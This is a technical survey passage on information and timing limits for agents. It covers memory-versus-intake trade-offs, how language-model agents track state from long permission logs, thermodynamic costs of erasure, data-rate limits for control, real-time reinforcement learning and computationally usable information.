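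In this world, memory helps only when the agent cannot take in the whole observation, which isolates the trade-off between remembering and observing again. The state changes with probability 0.2 at every step, so a record of the past can support no more than 80% confidence about the present. The latest observation is right 80% of the time, so it always outweighs the record, and an agent with unlimited memory does no better than one that believes its sensor.

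Suppose the agent can take in only 0.50 bits per step. Without memory, the best it can do is keep a noisy copy of each observation, which makes it wrong 26.5% of the time. With memory, it can keep its previous guess and switch with probability 0.7 whenever a new observation disagrees. It still takes in 0.50 bits per step, but it also retains 0.18 bits, and in the long run it is wrong only 24.4% of the time. An agent without memory would need to take in 0.62 bits per step to do as well, so here 0.18 bits of retention replace 0.12 bits of intake.

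In the second simulation, three horses run ten races. Each horse has a fitness f of 1, 2 or 3 and wins with probability proportional to exp(f). Between races, each horse's fitness rises by 1 with probability 0.1 and falls by 1 with probability 0.1, but always stays between 1 and 3. Before each race, two horses chosen at random run a side race, and the agent learns which won. The agent's memory state is a guess at the fitness of all three horses, and it bets on each horse in proportion to the chance of winning implied by that guess.

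An agent learns little from a single side race, because a horse one level fitter than its rival wins only 73% of the time and the result gives no information about the horse that stayed in the stable. The agent must therefore accumulate results, and fitness changes slowly enough for old results to remain useful. Fox and Tishby again found a trade-off between retention and intake, but this time the map was not convex. An agent may be able to reach some return with either of two pairs of caps, but not with caps halfway between them. The maps show the best rules the algorithm found, so a better search might find better ones.

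### Memory as a sensor and an actuator

Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II*, studied machines whose motion follows linear equations with normally distributed noise and whose costs are quadratic, which engineers call the LQG setting. The controller receives a reading y and its old memory m, and produces a control signal u and a new memory m′. Information from the old memory and the reading passes through one channel, and the controller minimises the mutual information I(m, y; u, m′) while keeping its cost below a given level.

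If the memory counts as part of the world, reading it is like using one more sensor, and writing it is like using one more actuator. The enlarged world has state (x, m), where x is the machine's state, and the controller observes (y, m) and acts with (u, m′). The controller reads the memory perfectly and sets it exactly, the memory has no noise of its own, and the objective does not depend directly on its contents. A controller with memory in the original world is therefore equivalent to a controller without memory in the enlarged one, so any method for designing memoryless controllers can also design controllers with memory.

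The reduction also implies that the memory should hold the controller's best estimate of x. Fox and Tishby proved that the controller can replace its memory with the best estimate of x given that memory, without changing its actions or raising its information rate. The estimate is a function of the old memory, so by the data processing inequality it cannot require more information. A memory with as many numbers as the machine's state is therefore always large enough. The proof covers only linear controllers, and a nonlinear one can sometimes do better when memory is limited.

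Fox and Tishby simulated two masses joined by springs and dampers. The state consists of two positions and two velocities, but the sensors measure only the positions. When the penalty on using information is very high, the best controller does nothing. As the penalty falls, it starts to control one pattern of motion, then another, at sharp thresholds. The controller without memory crosses two thresholds and the one with memory crosses four. At the two that only the controller with memory crosses, its performance improves suddenly and its information rate jumps. There, a little memory doesn't improve control enough to justify the penalty, but a substantial amount does. Past its second threshold, the controller with memory performs better than the other at the same information rate, and it comes close to the best performance possible without information limits while using very little information.

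### Language models that reread a log

An agent built on a language model often keeps its history in a log and rereads the log before each decision. This lets it observe its past again, provided it can work out the present state from a long text. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tested this with logs of computer permissions. The logs contain orders that grant, withdraw or reconfirm a service's right to write to a resource. Some grants expire, some apply to groups, and some resources accept writes only during an open window. Each order comes from an office with one of three ranks, and it takes effect only if that office ranks at least as high as the office that issued the order currently in force. At the end, the model must say whether a given service may write to a given resource.

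The logs come in pairs with the same background events and wording but opposite correct answers. The logs in a pair differ only in the order of the decisive events or in one field of those events. In one pair, a service receives a grant that is withdrawn and then reconfirmed in one log, but reconfirmed and then withdrawn in the other. A model that tracks which events occurred but not their order gives both logs the same answer and scores 50%.

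Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 83% after 8 events and no better than chance after 256. The table compares models given the full log with the same models given only a list of current permissions. A program built that list from the log, using a language model to interpret each line and a fixed rule to update the list.

| Reader | Log, 256 events | Current state, 256 events | Log, 1,024 events | Current state, 1,024 events |
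|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49% | 80% | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70% | 96% | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 85% | 98% | 52% | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% | 94% | 55% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 99% | 87% | 99% |

The state helped every reader, but for the strongest, gpt-oss-120b, it made a large difference only on long logs. Before running the stronger readers, Guo and Guo set the criterion that accuracy from the state should exceed accuracy from the log by at least 10 percentage points. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 4 points at 256 events and 7 at 512. At 1,024 events it was 12 points in one run and 9 in another, so that reader's threshold is about 1,024 events. In a second test, about shipments waiting for customs clearance, the same model scored 98% from the log at 256 events and 72% at 1,024, against 100% from the state. The length at which rereading fails therefore depends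 on the reader, and stronger models may well handle longer logs.

Most of the loss came from irrelevant material. Raising the number of events about the queried permission from 3 to 17 made no detectable difference, but more events about other permissions, or a longer log, clearly lowered performance. The log was distracting even when the model was also given the true state. Qwen2.5-14B scored 85% with the state alone and 67% with both.

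Rereading the log also takes more tokens each time than reading the state. At 1,024 events, gpt-oss-120b used about 28,000 tokens per decision with the log and 1,300 with the state. But building the state takes tokens too. For a log of 256 events, it took about 117,000, or 12,000 if the system could reuse the instructions common to every line. Answering a question took about 7,000 tokens with the log and about 740 with the state, so building the state saves tokens overall after about 19 questions, or 2 with reuse.

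### When the model keeps the record itself

Guo and Guo also asked Qwen2.5-14B to keep its own ledger of current permissions, rewriting it after every 16 events in at most 256 tokens. After 256 events, the model answered at chance level. The final ledgers averaged only 171 tokens, so it had not run out of room, but just 8 of 80 still mentioned the permission in question. The model dropped entries that looked inactive, and dropped entries never returned.

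The same model interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 individual log lines correctly, so reading the events was not the problem. When Guo and Guo gave it correctly interpreted updates and asked it only to apply them to a table, it scored 59%, compared with 80% when a program applied the rule. The score was about 70% when a program kept the table and the model only wrote new values, with no ability to delete anything. The running summaries that Lin and colleagues tested failed in a similar way.

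Selecting log lines by relevance fails for a different reason. Suppose a memory keeps b lines without regard to their order, and m alternating events concern the queried permission. Guo and Guo proved that in a pair of logs differing only in the order of the last two such events, every reader's average error is at least

1/2 − b/(m − 1).

If only 4 of 65 relevant lines are kept, the error is at least 44%, however capable the reader is. A selection rule does better if it is based on what the answer depends on. One retriever kept the whole log and, after receiving the question, selected every line that could affect the answer, in order. At 256 events, readers given those lines scored about as well as readers given the state.

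No theorem in the paper limits a reader who sees the whole log in order, because that reader could replay every event and recover the exact state. The decline with length was measured in particular models. The paper's bounds on memory size apply only to an agent that must carry everything in a limited memory, and they are far too low to explain the failures. The benchmark has 24 pairs of service and resource, each with six possible states if grants never expire, and 48 further yes-or-no facts, so an exact memory needs 24 log₂ 6 + 48 ≈ 110 bits. A token from a typical vocabulary can carry about 17 bits, so 7 tokens would be enough in principle, but the readers needed about 20 tokens for each entry in the state.

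Some of those 110 bits are needed only to keep the memory up to date. If we ignore groups and windows, a memory written once at the end needs 1 bit per pair, for yes or no. A memory updated after each event needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, per pair because it must also record the rank of the office behind each decision. The agent is never asked about rank, but without it the agent cannot tell whether the next order takes effect. The robot on the ring had to store the remainder of its position for the same reason.

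A store too small to hold the whole state loses facts at a predictable rate. If it holds C records and discards one at random whenever it needs room, a record survives each discard with probability 1 − 1/C. With ten records, a fact has a 35% chance of surviving ten discards. In tests with stores that held between a quarter and three quarters of the average state, Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 72% after 64 events to 56% after 256 and 51% after 1,024. These scores were close to Guo and Guo's predictions.

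### What an agent must retain

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, count the bits that an agent has to carry past a given point in a task. They group histories by what the rest of the task requires, much as the Myhill-Nerode theorem does. With N groups, an agent that must never fail needs at least log₂ N bits. In one example, an agent could have explored a program in any of six ways before fixing a time-zone bug. The remaining work depends only on which file to edit and which of two date formats to return. The six histories lead to four combinations of file and format, so the agent needs 2 bits. The same method gives the 110 bits for the permission log.

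Guo and Guo's readers had the whole history available, while Mehrotra and colleagues removed parts of it to test whether missing information caused the errors. In one task, each of four models had to recall any one of the last eight results but could see only the last four. When the needed result was missing, the models were right 11% of the time. Accuracy rose to 100% when the researchers restored that result, and was 0% when they instead added an irrelevant value of the same length.

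An agent with enough memory did not always keep the right things. One task required the last 16 results, and the memory could hold 16. A rule that kept the last 16 gave an accuracy of 93%. A common alternative, which discards the least recently used result, gave 41%, and restoring the discarded results brought accuracy back to 93%. Similarly, the ledgers of Guo and Guo failed even though they had unused space.

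An agent that has lost a result can sometimes recalculate it from earlier ones instead of observing again. The number of calculations depends on how the results are connected. In the test tasks, reconstruction took between 13 and 45 calculations on average if the agent saved each intermediate result. If it saved none, it had to recalculate the same intermediate results many times, and the average for the most densely connected task was about 11 billion calculations.

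The evidence from ordinary work is weaker. Among 3,592 runs of a software-writing agent, runs that needed more memory failed more often, but the association was no longer statistically significant after Mehrotra and colleagues adjusted for task length and difficulty. In another set of 4,987 runs, agents reread relevant files less often as more text accumulated after the last reading, and this decline was steeper in the runs that failed. This is consistent with failing agents neglecting to look again, but it doesn't show that rereading would have made those runs succeed.

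### The energy cost of overwriting

An agent with a fixed amount of memory has to overwrite old contents to make room for new ones. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing a bit takes work of at least

k T ln 2,

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing turns two possible states of the memory into one, which lowers the memory's entropy, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise. At body temperature, 310 K, the minimum is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

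Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, measured the heat released by erasing a bit, using a single microscopic particle that could rest in either of two wells, one for each value of the bit. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat settled at Landauer's minimum of k T ln 2. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) also confirmed the minimum with a trapped particle. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), erasing can take less work than k T ln 2 if the two states of the bit occupy different volumes.

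The minimum applies to erasing information, not to storing it. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) show that an agent with a supply of blank memory could copy information into it with almost no heat. But somebody has to prepare the blank memory, and an agent that reuses its own memory must do this itself. For that case, they use earlier work on the thermodynamics of learning to show that, under certain assumptions about the agent's physics, the agent releases at least k T ln 2 of heat for each bit its memory takes in beyond what it already held. The rate at which it takes in these new bits is the intake rate in Fox and Tishby's second inequality, so under those assumptions a higher intake rate raises the minimum heat the agent must release.

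Some stored information also wastes energy. Still and colleagues, in *The thermodynamics of prediction* (2012), considered a system driven by a changing signal. Let I_mem be the information that the system's state contains about the present signal, and I_pred the information it contains about the next one. While the signal changes, the system dissipates on average

k T ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred),

with both quantities in bits. Suppose a one-bit memory matches a binary signal 80% of the time, and the signal flips with probability 0.2. The memory contains 0.28 bits about the present signal but only 0.10 bits about the next, so the system wastes the energy equivalent of 0.18 bits at each change.

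Later authors call this surplus "nostalgia". It is only part of the energy that a system wastes over a full cycle, but *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) found that it comes close to the total when the signal drives the system strongly and the system responds quickly. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) gives a related result for finite-memory machines that generate a pattern. Their unavoidable waste depends on how much information they store about the pattern's past that is absent from its future and that they later discard.

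*Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) concludes that any energy-efficient system, even a single molecule, must at least implicitly model its surroundings without needless detail. Here, a detail is needless if it doesn't help predict the surroundings, regardless of whether it helps the agent earn reward. Remembering the lamp's colour would therefore waste no energy, because it perfectly predicts the next colour, even though knowing it never helps the agent find the prize.

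For known agents, these minimum costs are tiny. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum would allow it

20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹

erasures per second. That is about four trillion times the rate at which all the cones of one eye can transmit information, by Zheng and Meister's estimate. It would be enough to overwrite the brain's entire synaptic storage about 17 million times a second. Takahashi and Hayashi likewise describe the limit as far beyond current hardware. The retention and intake rates of known agents therefore depend on how their memories and connections work, long before Landauer's bound becomes relevant.

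## Acting in time: bits per step and delay

An agent that discards a fact and relies on observing it again later must do so before the world has changed too much. Some systems, such as a pole balanced on a robot's hand, move away from where the agent wants them, and move faster the further they have gone. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem implies that holding such a system steady takes a minimum amount of information per step, and the data-rate theorem of control theory gives that minimum.

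### An interval that stretches and shrinks

Suppose the pole's tilt X changes at each step to

X′ = aX + U + V,

where U is the agent's correction and V is a disturbance that can take any value in a range of width W. If a is greater than 1, an uncorrected tilt keeps growing. The agent knows only that X lies somewhere in an interval of width Δ. Three things then happen to this interval at each step:

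1. The sensor sends R bits. The agent does best in the worst case if these bits show which of 2^R equal parts of the interval contains X, which cuts the width to Δ/2^R.
2. The world stretches the remaining part by a factor of a.
3. The disturbance adds W.

The correction moves the interval back to the centre but can't make it narrower. The new width is therefore

Δ′ = (a/2^R) Δ + W.

If 2^R is no larger than a, the width grows without limit, so control requires R > log₂ a. Above that rate, the width settles at W/(1 − a/2^R).

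With a = 3, the agent needs more than 1.58 bits per step. If it gets 1 bit, its uncertainty interval grows by half at each step, and after ten steps it is 58 times as wide even without disturbances. If it gets 2 bits, the interval shrinks by a quarter before the disturbance widens it again, and its width settles at 4W. A sensor with three possible messages is not quite enough, because it exactly cancels the stretching but the disturbance still adds W to the width at every step.

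Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, use the same argument and point out an exception. If a = 4 but the disturbance is always either −1 or 1, the sensor only has to report which of the two occurred, so one bit per step is enough, even though log₂ 4 = 2.

The argument also assumes that disturbances have a maximum size. If they don't, one will eventually push X far outside the range that a fixed set of messages can describe. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that control is still possible if very large disturbances are rare enough. The smallest sufficient number of messages is the whole part of a, plus 1. That is four messages, or 2 bits, for a = 3, and two messages, or 1 bit, for any a that is at least 1 but less than 2.

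In their one-bit scheme, the sensor usually sends the sign of X, but occasionally uses its bit to report whether X is still inside the expected interval. If X has left the interval, the agent stops correcting and widens the interval by a large factor at each step until the sensor reports that X is inside again. The agent must remember earlier bits to interpret the current one, so the scheme uses memory to make up for a narrow sensor.

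A system with several dimensions can stretch uncertainty in some directions and shrink it in others. The stretching factors are the sizes of the eigenvalues λᵢ of the matrix that describes its motion, and the minimum rate becomes

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|,

where the sum includes only directions with |λᵢ| of at least 1. As Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, recount, Tatikonda and Mitter established this condition for bounded disturbances. Nair and Evans showed that it also holds for unbounded ones when the aim is to keep the mean squared deviation finite. A system with factors of 2, 1.2 and 0.3 requires 1 + 0.26 = 1.26 bits per step. The third direction adds nothing because errors in it die out without help. A system with thousands of dimensions may therefore require very few bits, if only one or two of them are unstable.

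### Why channel capacity is not enough

The discussion so far assumes that every message arrives intact. For a noisy channel, the usual measure is Shannon's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry bits with as few errors as desired. Reaching that rate may require coding in long blocks, and an agent balancing a pole can't wait for a block to end before it acts.

Sahai and Mitter demonstrate the problem with a channel that has infinite capacity. Each message contains the exact value of X, but the channel loses half the messages at random. Whenever a message arrives, the agent cancels the whole error. If a = 1.5, the squared error grows by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25 with each step in a run of losses, while the probability of a run lasting that long halves. The product of these factors is 1.125, which is greater than 1, so longer runs contribute more to the average and the mean squared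 error grows without limit. The mean absolute error stays finite because 1.5 × ½ = 0.75, which is less than 1. Whether the channel is good enough therefore depends on how heavily the agent's cost function penalizes large errors. With a = 3, the channel would have to lose fewer than one message in nine to keep the mean squared error finite.

The difficulty comes from acting on the messages, because a controller's mistakes change the next X. Suppose instead that another agent already keeps X under control, and an onlooker only receives reports of X over the same lossy channel. If the onlooker guesses zero whenever a report is missing, its mean squared error is half the mean square of X, and its mistakes do not affect the next X.

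Sahai and Mitter's replacement for Shannon's capacity is anytime capacity. The receiver keeps revising its estimates of all past messages, and the probability that any message more than d steps old is still wrong must be at most

K × 2^(−αd)

for some constant K. The anytime capacity C(α) is the highest rate at which the channel can meet this condition, and α measures how quickly old errors must disappear. To keep the average of |X|^η finite, an agent needs a channel with

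C(η log₂ a) ≥ log₂ a.

For a = 3 and squared error (η = 2), the channel must carry 1.58 bits per step, and the probability that a mistake remains uncorrected must fall ninefold with each step. The fall must be ninefold because a mistake's effect on X triples at each step, which multiplies its squared effect by nine. Sahai and Mitter also proved a converse, that enough anytime capacity makes control possible if the sensor can see which messages reached the agent.

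Anytime capacity can be far below Shannon's capacity, but the two are equal for some channels, such as one that adds normally distributed noise to a signal of limited average power. If the agent's corrections have a maximum strength, it can't recover once X has gone too far, so it needs a channel that can carry log₂ a bits per step with no errors after a finite delay. A channel that sometimes loses messages can't do this, however low the rate, because any number of messages in a row could be lost.

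### What extra bits buy

The minimum rate only keeps errors from growing for ever. Kostina and Hassibi studied how the cost falls as the rate rises further. For a one-dimensional system with normally distributed disturbances of variance σ², their formula implies that the lowest achievable mean squared error is

σ² / (1 − a²/4^R).

The table compares this with the interval calculation for a = 3.

| Bits per step | Width of the interval, in units of W | Lowest mean squared error, in units of σ² |
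|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | – | 48 |
| 1.7 | – | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

Just above the minimum rate, an extra tenth of a bit per step cuts the error to a seventh of its value. Beyond 3 bits per step, more information barely reduces the error, because the remaining error comes from the latest disturbance, which no agent could have observed in time. A designer who knows *a* can therefore estimate roughly how much bandwidth is worth providing.

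In this formula, R is a rate of directed information, so it belongs with the caps on average information, not the hard caps on the number of messages. Real messages need somewhat more bits than R. Kostina and Hassibi tested a simple scheme in which the sensor rounds the difference between the true state and the agent's prediction and sends only that, using shorter codes for likelier values. For a system with a = 2, the scheme came within about 0.7 bits of their lower bound at every cost they plotted, and the gap vanished at low cost. They left open whether a sensor with a fixed number of bits per step could do nearly as well.

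These formulas rely on linear motion. For any system, linear or not, Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, proved that if F is the smallest rate of directed information that achieves a given cost over n steps, the smallest average message length lies between F and

F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n.

When F is 100 bits, the requirement is between 100 and about 109. When F is 1 bit, the lower bound is 1 and the upper bound is more than 5, so the result is not very informative about agents with very narrow channels. The proof shows that suitable codes exist but doesn't provide a practical one.

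F is also hard to calculate, because the agent's rule may depend on the whole history. Even with two states and two actions, a rule for ten steps has about 700,000 free parameters, and the number grows with every further step. *Single-Letterization of Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Static Time-Invariant Control (STIC) Systems* (Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina, 2026) identifies a class of systems that avoids this growth. In these systems the next state depends only on the latest action, as when the rating a website displays influences the next customer's choice. The long-run F is then the smallest value of I(X;U | U′) over all rules that meet the cost limit and give U and U′ the same distribution, where X is the state, U the action and U′ the previous action. This minimization is convex, and with two states and two actions it involves only eight probabilities, however long the agent runs.

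### Which directions a memoryless controller watches

When information is scarce, an agent also has to choose which parts of the system to control. *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I* (Fox and Tishby, 2016) works out this choice for memoryless controllers, which act only on the current reading. The setting is again LQG, with a penalty of 1/β per nat of information.

For each direction of motion, let λ be the cost that the first small amount of information about it would save, per nat. If λ is at or below the price, the agent ignores that direction completely. Otherwise, its action reflects a share

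1 − 1/(βλ)

of the variation that the sensor reveals there. Suppose two directions have λ = 4 and λ = 1. At a price of 2 per nat, the agent uses half of the variation in the first and none in the second. At a price of ½, it uses 7/8 of the first and half of the second. This is water-filling again, with directions of motion in place of the quantities that share a memory.

A direction's λ depends on how much the state varies in it, how well the sensor shows it and how much the actuators can affect it. The agent ignores a large, clearly visible wobble if it can't influence it. λ also changes as control improves, because a well-controlled direction varies less, so the agent has to calculate the λ values and its policy together. Fox and Tishby describe the order in which the agent starts attending to directions in systems that are stable without control. In an unstable system, the data-rate theorem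 requires some information about the unstable directions, however heavily information use is penalized.

### Old readings

A reading can also lose value by arriving late. If the agent balancing the pole has a perfect sensor with no delay, its uncertainty about the next tilt is W. If the same readings arrive one step late, the effect of one disturbance triples and another disturbance is added, so the width is 3W + W = 4W. A perfect sensor with one step of delay is thus no better in this case than a prompt sensor that sends 2 bits. With both the 2-bit limit and one step of delay, the width is 13W, and a second step of delay raises it to 40W. A fixed delay doesn't raise the minimum number of messages, as Kostina and colleagues note, but each step of delay more than triples the uncertainty.

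Delay also limits how fast a robot can safely move. Suppose a robot can see obstacles up to s metres ahead, takes τ seconds to notice one and start braking, and slows down by b metres per second every second. It travels vτ metres before it brakes and v²/2b metres while braking, so its speed v is safe only if

vτ + v²/2b ≤ s.

With a sensing range of s = 10 metres and braking of b = 5 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is 10 metres per second with no delay, 7.8 with a delay of half a second and 6.2 with a delay of one second. A vision system that sees farther can lower the safe speed if it takes longer to process each image. For example, if a new system extends the range to 12 metres but increases the delay from half a second to one second, the highest safe speed falls from 7.8 to 7.0 metres per second.

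Majumdar and colleagues mention earlier work that derives speed limits of this kind for robots in unknown surroundings. Their own upper bounds on reward for a given sensor assume unlimited computation, so they ignore the time it takes. They also describe a limit that remains however short the delay. Above a critical speed in a forest of randomly placed obstacles, with probability 1, no path avoids collisions forever.

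### Choosing while the world moves

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment does not change while the agent chooses an action. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, modeled an environment that keeps changing during that time. The agent has exactly one step to choose an action, and during that step the environment changes in response to the previously chosen action.

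The agent then needs to know more than the world state to choose well. Suppose a robot is one cell to the left of its goal. If its pending action is to move right, it should now choose to stay, because it will already be at the goal when the new choice takes effect. If its pending action is to stay, it should choose to move right. The agent must therefore treat the pair (state, pending action) as the state. Ramstedt and Pal proved that real-time interaction with the original world is equivalent to turn-based interaction with a world that has this enlarged state. This is also the same as adding a constant delay of one step.

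The change makes learning harder for algorithms not designed for it. Many of them estimate the value of each action in each state. In the enlarged world, an action only becomes the new pending action and doesn't affect the next reward or world state, so the algorithm needs two updates instead of one to connect an action with its consequences. Ramstedt and Pal found that Soft Actor-Critic, a leading algorithm at the time, controlled simulated robots worse in real time than when the simulation paused for each decision.

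Ramstedt and Pal's own algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, has the rule for pending actions built in instead of learning it from data. In real time, it learned faster than Soft Actor-Critic and earned more reward. It also beat Soft Actor-Critic running with pauses on four of six simulated robots and in simulated driving. Ramstedt and Pal think this second advantage may come from using one neural network both to choose actions and to estimate value, which their real-time formulation makes possible. It can't come from handling delay better, since the paused version had no delay.

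### Slow models in staggered parallel

A large neural network may take many steps to choose one action. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) considered a world that follows some default behaviour, such as standing still, whenever the agent has no action ready. They divided the agent's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of that of an ideal policy that acts at every step, into three parts.

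Let T be the total running time, t_world the length of one world step, t_act the average time between the agent's actions, and k the number of world steps that one decision takes. Let p be the probability of the most likely next state, for the state and action where that probability is lowest. A higher p means a more predictable world. Ignoring constant factors, the worst-case losses are as follows.

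| Loss | Size | With enough staggered processes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and exploring | at least √(T/t_act) | Remains, but can fade per second |
| Inaction | T/t_world − T/t_act | Disappears in the long run |
| Delay | at least (T/t_act) × (1 − p^k) | Remains unless the world is deterministic |

Suppose a game runs at 60 frames per second and a model takes half a second to choose an action. A single copy of the model acts on 2 frames per second and leaves the other 58 to the default behaviour. The resulting loss continues at the same rate however long the agent learns. This is a worst case because it assumes the default is always worse than the best action. The agent would lose much less if the default were to stand still and that were usually the best action.

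Riemer and colleagues propose running many copies at once. With 30 copies, each starting one frame after the previous one, a copy finishes at every frame. The starts must be staggered because copies that start together also finish together and overwrite one another's actions. In one version, every copy waits until the longest decision time seen so far has passed, which keeps the actions evenly spaced. Another version uses the average decision time. It needs fewer copies when decision times vary, but the actions are less evenly spaced, which makes learning harder.

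The copies raise the agent's processing rate but don't make any single decision faster, so each action still responds to a screen that is 30 frames old. In a deterministic game this may not matter, because the agent can work out the current screen from the old one. With k = 30, the factor 1 − p^k is 0.26 if p is 0.99 and 0.96 if p is 0.9. The agent also can't use Ramstedt and Pal's remedy of including pending actions in the state, because when a copy starts to compute, the other 29 haven't yet finished choosing the actions that will come before its own.

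Riemer and colleagues tested the method on Game Boy and Atari games that ran at normal speed without pausing for the agent, using networks with about 1 million to 1 billion parameters. In Pokémon Blue, where a slow player can still win, agents with 100 million parameters won battles and caught Pokémon faster when they used staggered copies and learned in separate processes than when they alternated between acting and learning. Slow players do worse in Tetris because the pieces keep falling. Single-copy Tetris agents with 1 million parameters or more did no better than random play, while staggered agents still earned far more with about a billion.

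The Atari results reflect the part of the loss that staggering can't remove. In Krull, a fairly predictable game, agents beat the human benchmark even with long delays. In Boxing, where the opponent moves very randomly, agents with slow models had great difficulty staying at the human level.

The number of copies needed to act at every frame rose roughly in proportion to both the decision time and the number of parameters. A network ten times as large therefore needs about ten times as many copies, and total computation grows about tenfold. Riemer and colleagues gave every copy its own processor core and expect smaller gains when copies compete for the same memory and bandwidth. More copies also don't help with problems that are too hard to compute at any realistic speed.

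Staggering let the large networks keep up with the games, but the experiments don't establish that a large model is worth its delay. As a check, Riemer and colleagues ran networks with 1 million parameters and added artificial delay to match that of the larger ones. In these initial tests, the small networks performed about as well as the large ones.

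## Information the agent receives but cannot extract

An agent that has to act in time may also fail to use much of the information its sensors deliver. Mutual information includes everything an observer with unlimited computing power could work out from a signal. Majumdar and colleagues' upper bounds on reward therefore hold for every agent, but they can be far above what a slow agent can achieve.

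### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. Suppose it stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the output has at most 128 bits of entropy. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed and discard those whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far. Soon after the 128th bit, it would almost certainly know all the rest. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

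*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard cryptographic definition of a secure pseudorandom generator. A generator is secure if no fast test can tell its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. A test is fast if its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the seed. Equivalently, no fast predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Secure generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography relies on them.

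Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. Its total reward would be about 999,900 with unlimited computing power and about 500,000 with any realistic amount. A better sensor or larger memory would not help, because the agent already sees every bit and could store them all.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information by how much it improves the predictions of a particular observer. The observer can use only predictors from a family V. Each predictor f gives probabilities for Y, either with or without seeing X. Let

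H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y|X)],

and let H_V(Y) be the same minimum when the predictor doesn't see X. The usable information from X to Y is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Usable information equals the mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore the input X. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the gain on a single occasion can be negative, when the observer would have predicted better without the input.

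Suppose two lamps are each on or off at random. A prize is behind the left door if the lamps match and behind the right door if they differ. The agent's predictor can only give each lamp a weight, add the weights of the lamps that are on to a constant, and turn the total into a probability. Together the lamps provide 1 bit of mutual information about the prize's location. But the best predictor of this kind always gives each door a probability of ½, so the usable information is 0. If an earlier stage replaces the first lamp's reading with a signal showing whether the lamps match, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

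Under the data processing inequality, mutual information cannot increase in this way, and here it stays at 1 bit. The extra stage only puts the information into a form the predictor can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages, which are far more useful to a reader after decryption. They argue that turning an image's pixels into features before classifying it helps for the same reason.

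Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. An observer limited to fast computations therefore gets far more usable information about the product from the primes than about the primes from the product.

One objection is that the result depends on the choice of V. The lamps provide 0 bits or 1 bit depending on the predictor, and nothing about the lamps determines which figure is right. Xu and colleagues reply that stating the assumptions openly is "a feature instead of a bug". They also show that if V is simple enough, a modest number of samples gives a reliable estimate, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. For an embedded agent, the choice of V is less arbitrary than the objection suggests, because the agent's hardware limits which predictors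 it can run.

Another problem, raised by Finzi and colleagues, is that a limit on computing time in V restricts how long a predictor may run, but not how long it takes to find the predictor. Suppose V contains every program that answers within a second, and an enemy encrypts all messages with the same key. One program in V contains that key and decrypts the messages at once. The messages therefore provide a lot of usable information under the definition, even if nobody could ever find that program.

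### Separating structure from apparent randomness

A measure of unpredictability also doesn't show how much there is to learn. Finzi and colleagues set a limit T on computing time and look for the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X using the program's predictions. For the best program, |P| is the epiplexity of the data and the second term is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

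Suppose the data consist of 10,000 blocks of 100 bits. Each block is one of two fixed patterns, chosen by a coin flip, and the patterns have no regularity of their own. The data take a million bits to write out in full. The best program stores both patterns, which takes 200 bits plus a little code, and then needs 1 bit per block to identify its pattern. The epiplexity is therefore a little over 200 bits, and the time-bounded entropy is 10,000 bits.

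For a secure generator's million-bit output, the time-bounded entropy is almost a million bits, while the epiplexity is at most a small constant. This is because a model can save 20 bits on at most one in 2²⁰ of all possible strings. If a fast model saved 20 bits on the generator's output noticeably more often than that, checking for the saving would quickly distinguish the output from random bits, which a secure generator rules out. For an observer with limited time, a deterministic program has therefore turned 128 bits of apparent randomness into nearly a million.

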